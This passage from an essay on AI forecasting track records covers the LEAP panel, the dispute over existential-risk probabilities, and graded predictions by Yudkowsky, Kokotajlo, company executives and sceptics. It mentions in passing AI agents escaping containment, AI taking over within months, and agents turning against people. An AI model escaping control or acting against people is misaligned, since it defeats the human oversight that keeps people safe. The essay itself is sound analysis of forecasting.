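(The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, whose results the organizers added some weeks after the survey opened.)

These forecasts were good on most of the benchmarks, and on six of the seven measures they were closer than a forecast of no change from the starting figure. The exception was public concern, where the no-change forecast was closer. Epoch AI did not compare the benchmark forecasts with a forecast that extended the existing trend, which would have been a harder test.

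The respondents were unusually optimistic about AI and were forecasting only a year ahead, but their forecasts of AI revenue were still too low by almost a factor of two. This was partly because the starting figure used old data for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling even the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

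Epoch AI also compared near-term forecasting scores between people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in the tournament, good scores on near-term questions did not show whose long-term view was right. One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark results but disagree about how much benchmarks matter.

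### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that it plans to continue through 2028. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute asks the same questions of 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, comparison groups that the AI Impacts surveys lack. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons.

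The panel has a sensible design, but the institute misreported one of its first results. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 60% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 5% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected vote share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%, and the most likely share is 90%, but neither equals the panelist's 60% probability.

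Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the paper, defended the method but agreed that the wording needed a qualification. By early December the institute had rewritten the claim to refer to a share of panelists. Bouchard also complained that the "slow" scenario already contained a good deal of progress, which might push answers upward. Murphy replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Only a test with different scenarios could show how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers.

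In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert thought it 80% likely that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, so the year by which they would give it a 50% chance overall must be later.

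Since the previous summer, both groups had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. The update also included a forecast about a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled human would need. In late April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

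The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. In November 2026, METR wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's figures are for 50% success, so they don't settle whether the experts' date was too late. But if lengths at 80% success grew at the same pace, they would have passed eight hours around October 2026.

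The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one since the prizes began in 2000. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI reported it that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

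If the institute counts the proof, the three forecasts score 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. The proof may not count for the earliest date, 2027. Some panelists had given low forecasts because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, and on that reading the 2027 question would resolve "no" despite the proof. But many of those with low forecasts had doubted that AI could do the mathematics. They argued from the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or wrote that such problems need "truly out of the box thinking" beyond current AI. The base rate is the kind of naive baseline that did so well in the 2022 tournament, but here it favored the wrong outcome.

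Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers, so expertise seems to have made little difference to this forecast. The experts disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. One question can't show which experts forecast better, but the panel will keep asking the same people other questions.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

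No such check is available for the most alarming forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in 2024, in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. An insurer can count past accidents and a physicist can calculate from a tested theory, but for extinction by AI there are no past cases and no such theory. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and a good record on common events does not validate it for an event that may happen once or never. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. (Narayanan is also a co-author of the LEAP paper, which is consistent enough, since most of its questions have outcomes that someone can check.)

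The wording of the question can also change the number enormously. Bouchard points to an earlier survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. In the discussion under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter.

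Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already conceded much of this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing usable forecasts of existential risk because feedback is so slow. They propose reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Forecasts can then be scored within weeks, but the method rewards agreement even when the group is wrong. In 2022, anyone who correctly guessed that superforecasters would put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold at about 2% would have scored well.

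Tetlock and colleagues replied to Taleb that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down, and this is also the better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. If a government counts only the money and spends $1 billion to avert a loss of $1 trillion, it is acting as if the spending lowers the chance of that loss by at least 0.1 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for measures that are cheap or worth having anyway. But for an expensive one, such as a long halt to AI development, the government has to judge the odds, and the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed on those by a factor of eight.

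## Individual commentators and their records

Individual commentators are harder to score than panels. Tournament organizers write the questions, and everyone answers the same ones, but a commentator chooses what to predict and how precisely. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, however powerful, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were getting this right little more than a year later. LeCun could be proved wrong because he said this would never happen. A commentator who says that something will happen eventually can't be proved wrong yet, and one who adds "if progress continues" can blame a failed prediction on stalled progress.

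### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. In April and May 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores and combines predictions, twice moved their estimated date for an early form of general AI several years closer. The second move followed the release of Gato, a single model that could both chat and play games. Yudkowsky, who did not forecast on the site, wrote on Twitter about watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions".

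On the forum LessWrong, Jotto999 (2022) argued in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that some of Yudkowsky's remarks implied a forecasting record he didn't have. Jotto999 thought anyone who criticizes scored forecasts should publish their own, and cited Tetlock in support. The complaint resembles Taleb's because it concerns a reputation for foresight with no record behind it.

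Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, objected that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo believed his own forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were better than Metaculus's, but he could not point to a record because few AGI questions had resolved. He thought outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

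Yudkowsky replied that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what date Metaculus would show in three years, which implied that the date would move again, and it moved within a month. Eli Tyre, another user, answered that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Predicting a move was also easy because the date was so volatile. It stood at 2036 in July 2022, 2043 that September, and later 2038, so the direction was not very predictable.

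Yudkowsky's admirers also pointed to his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about how AI would develop. Zack Davis noted that Hanson had expected AI to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models have refuted that. But Davis warned that judging afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a track record. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky did better in the debate overall, especially on how soon AI would matter. But he thought Yudkowsky looked worse on the central question of whether a small group could suddenly take over the world with AI, because progress was coming from billion-dollar projects.

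Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one bet with numbers. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance, and Christiano 8%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. That counts in Yudkowsky's favor, but both men had thought it unlikely, and Christiano had expected the result of the bet to be mostly noise.

Jotto999 was right that Yudkowsky had no meaningful forecasting record, but without one, nobody can show that he is an empty suit either. Jotto999 also argued that Yudkowsky's implied odds of human extinction were about a thousand times too high, because forecasters with good scores gave far lower odds. The tournament results don't support that inference, since participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

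One participant, Elizabeth van Nostrand, mentioned Taleb by name. She wrote that people can have valuable ideas without being good at narrow predictions, and gave black swans as an example. She also found it annoying that the media credit Taleb whenever something unexpected happens.

### Scenarios with dates

Kokotajlo has published much more that can be checked. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which described how each year up to 2026 might plausibly go. Scott Alexander wrote of this scenario, "He got it all right", in *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post about Kokotajlo's next scenario, though he then listed several things Kokotajlo had got wrong.

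*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of Kokotajlo's claims about 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. The share of correct claims fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, which was unavoidable for claims such as "The hype is building". Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for individual claims, so nobody can compute a Brier score.

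In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the scenario with him. He had foreseen chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, followed by agents that check one another's work. But he expected companies to train agents on video games, and they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He also expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda, but there was less than he had feared, and the internet mostly didn't split into ideological camps as he had expected.

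Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up, but most of his political and cultural ones did not. Nardo's explanation is that people could forecast AI's abilities by extending steady trends, and politics has no such trends. If so, a forecaster's good record on AI's abilities gives little reason to trust their predictions of how governments will respond.

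Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and contains many more numbers than his first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. It put OpenAI's annual revenue at $18 billion, and the company reached about $20 billion.

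The *AI 2027* team reports two results for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as their model's central path, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. The second figure belongs in their track record because the published curve was the forecast that readers saw. Todd still ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, because nearly everyone else underestimated progress by a larger margin.

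*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, four as still open or too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to rationalize later.

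### Revisions and excuses

Some experts in Tetlock's study said the event they had predicted was still coming, a defense that could never be proved wrong. Forecasters who keep changing their AI timelines can appear to be doing the same. To tell an honest revision from an excuse, it helps to check whether the forecaster recorded a probability beforehand and whether they count the change as a miss.

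The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts often. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

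The large change came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November at under 4%. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at only 50%. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

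The group had published its earlier probabilities, and it says its model was wrong and looks for the reasons, so this revision passes on both questions. The group set its scenario in 2027, then forecast later dates, and has now returned to 2027. If the event happens that year, the first and latest forecasts should count in the group's favor, and those in between should count against it.

Discussing his propaganda forecast with Collier, Kokotajlo said that he had "basically missed this", but also that the effect might be exactly as big as he had predicted without anyone realizing it. That may be true, but if such a large effect could go unnoticed, no evidence could count against the forecast.

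Todd acknowledges his forecasting errors. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off".

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month as the AI Futures Project. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he writes, he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That is his recollection, but in an essay from June 2025 he also gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as people do by 2032. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he had spent a year and a half arguing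 that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness. He was swayed most by mathematics, where AI had solved hundreds of well-defined problems, because he thinks AI research consists largely of problems of that kind.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who revised their timelines that month, including Christiano, who now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz presents many of these revisions as reactions to METR's report, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

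Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still has longer timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure were exactly 50%, the event happening would favor him by a factor of 2.5 (0.5 divided by 0.2), and its not happening would favor Erdil by a factor of 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5). Neither result would settle who is the better forecaster. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he also made forecasts that people can check sooner. He expects that by next year AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

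### Executives and sceptics

Heads of AI companies have made many forecasts with specific dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a tracker with no named author, had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted one as a success, the forecast of an Olympiad gold. The forecasts it graded as misses include Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

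Todd judges company leaders much less harshly than the tracker does. He finds that they were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The two verdicts are compatible because the tracker counts anything late as a miss. A year's delay hardly matters to a government planning for the 2030s, but it makes a six-month forecast a bad one for a business deciding whom to hire.

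Elon Musk has a longer list of missed dates. In April 2019, he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, quotes Musk's 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against it, and he was right. An earlier forecast cannot be judged yet. In 2022, Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged him to bet on it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

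In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

Marcus's most specific commitment is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Three others are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. AI must do at least one of these three for Brundage to win, because it can fail at most two tasks.

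If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity; if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even. However, both men have promised to donate whoever wins, so they are mainly risking their reputations. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. The bet has a year to run, and Marcus could win it even though he was badly wrong about mathematics.

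Few sceptics commit themselves this far. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. He published dated predictions in January 2018 and has graded them in public since, according to the discussion thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*. The computer scientist Cal Newport is more typical. His *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* treats superintelligence as far-fetched but gives no date, and a reader asked him whether he thought it impossible or merely more than twenty years away. He did make one checkable claim, that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demos, but METR's results had made it out of date by May 2026.

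Sceptics make excuses too. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago his most sceptical colleagues would have named two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents escaping containment and AI solving Millennium Prize Problems. He complains that sceptics say no one ever denied these things would happen, and name a new sign, now that both have happened. This is the reverse of the bad-timing excuse. But Aaronson names no one and relies on memory, so his colleagues' record is as hard to check as Yudkowsky's.

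### Futurists and fame

Reviews of older futurists have reached opposite conclusions. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky argued that futurists' records seem fine, based on Arb Research's scoring of predictions by three science fiction writers. Later that year, the programmer Dan Luu graded a different group, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that most of their predictions had failed. He also thought Karnofsky's verdict depended on generous grading.

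*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* grades Kokotajlo's first scenario on Arb's scale, from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right). Kokotajlo averaged about 1.4 and Isaac Asimov 0.82, but the paper calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. Kokotajlo's graded claims extended at most about three years ahead.

These reviews cannot test Taleb's claim that more famous experts make worse forecasts. Tetlock could compare sought-after political experts with obscure ones because both had answered his questions, whereas graders of AI commentary have mostly picked people who were already well known. Todd's results are weak evidence against Taleb's claim, since famous company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than superforecasters'. But leaders know what their companies are about to release, and AI improved faster than most people expected during this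 period, which makes anyone who habitually predicts fast progress look more skilled than they are.

### Dates and arguments

A commentator who predicts timing badly may still understand the subject. Marcus's failed forecast about mathematics doesn't refute his criticisms of how language models work, which other researchers can test directly. Likewise, Kokotajlo's success in predicting AI agents doesn't prove that such agents will turn against people.

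Newport's main complaint about Yudkowsky is that he explains why superintelligence would be dangerous but never how anyone would build it. Neither man's forecasting record can settle whether this is a gap in the argument. But some arguments rely partly on forecasts. Newport dismisses the idea that AI could build better AI partly because the coding models of the time seemed so weak, and that part of his case has to be judged by how later models performed.
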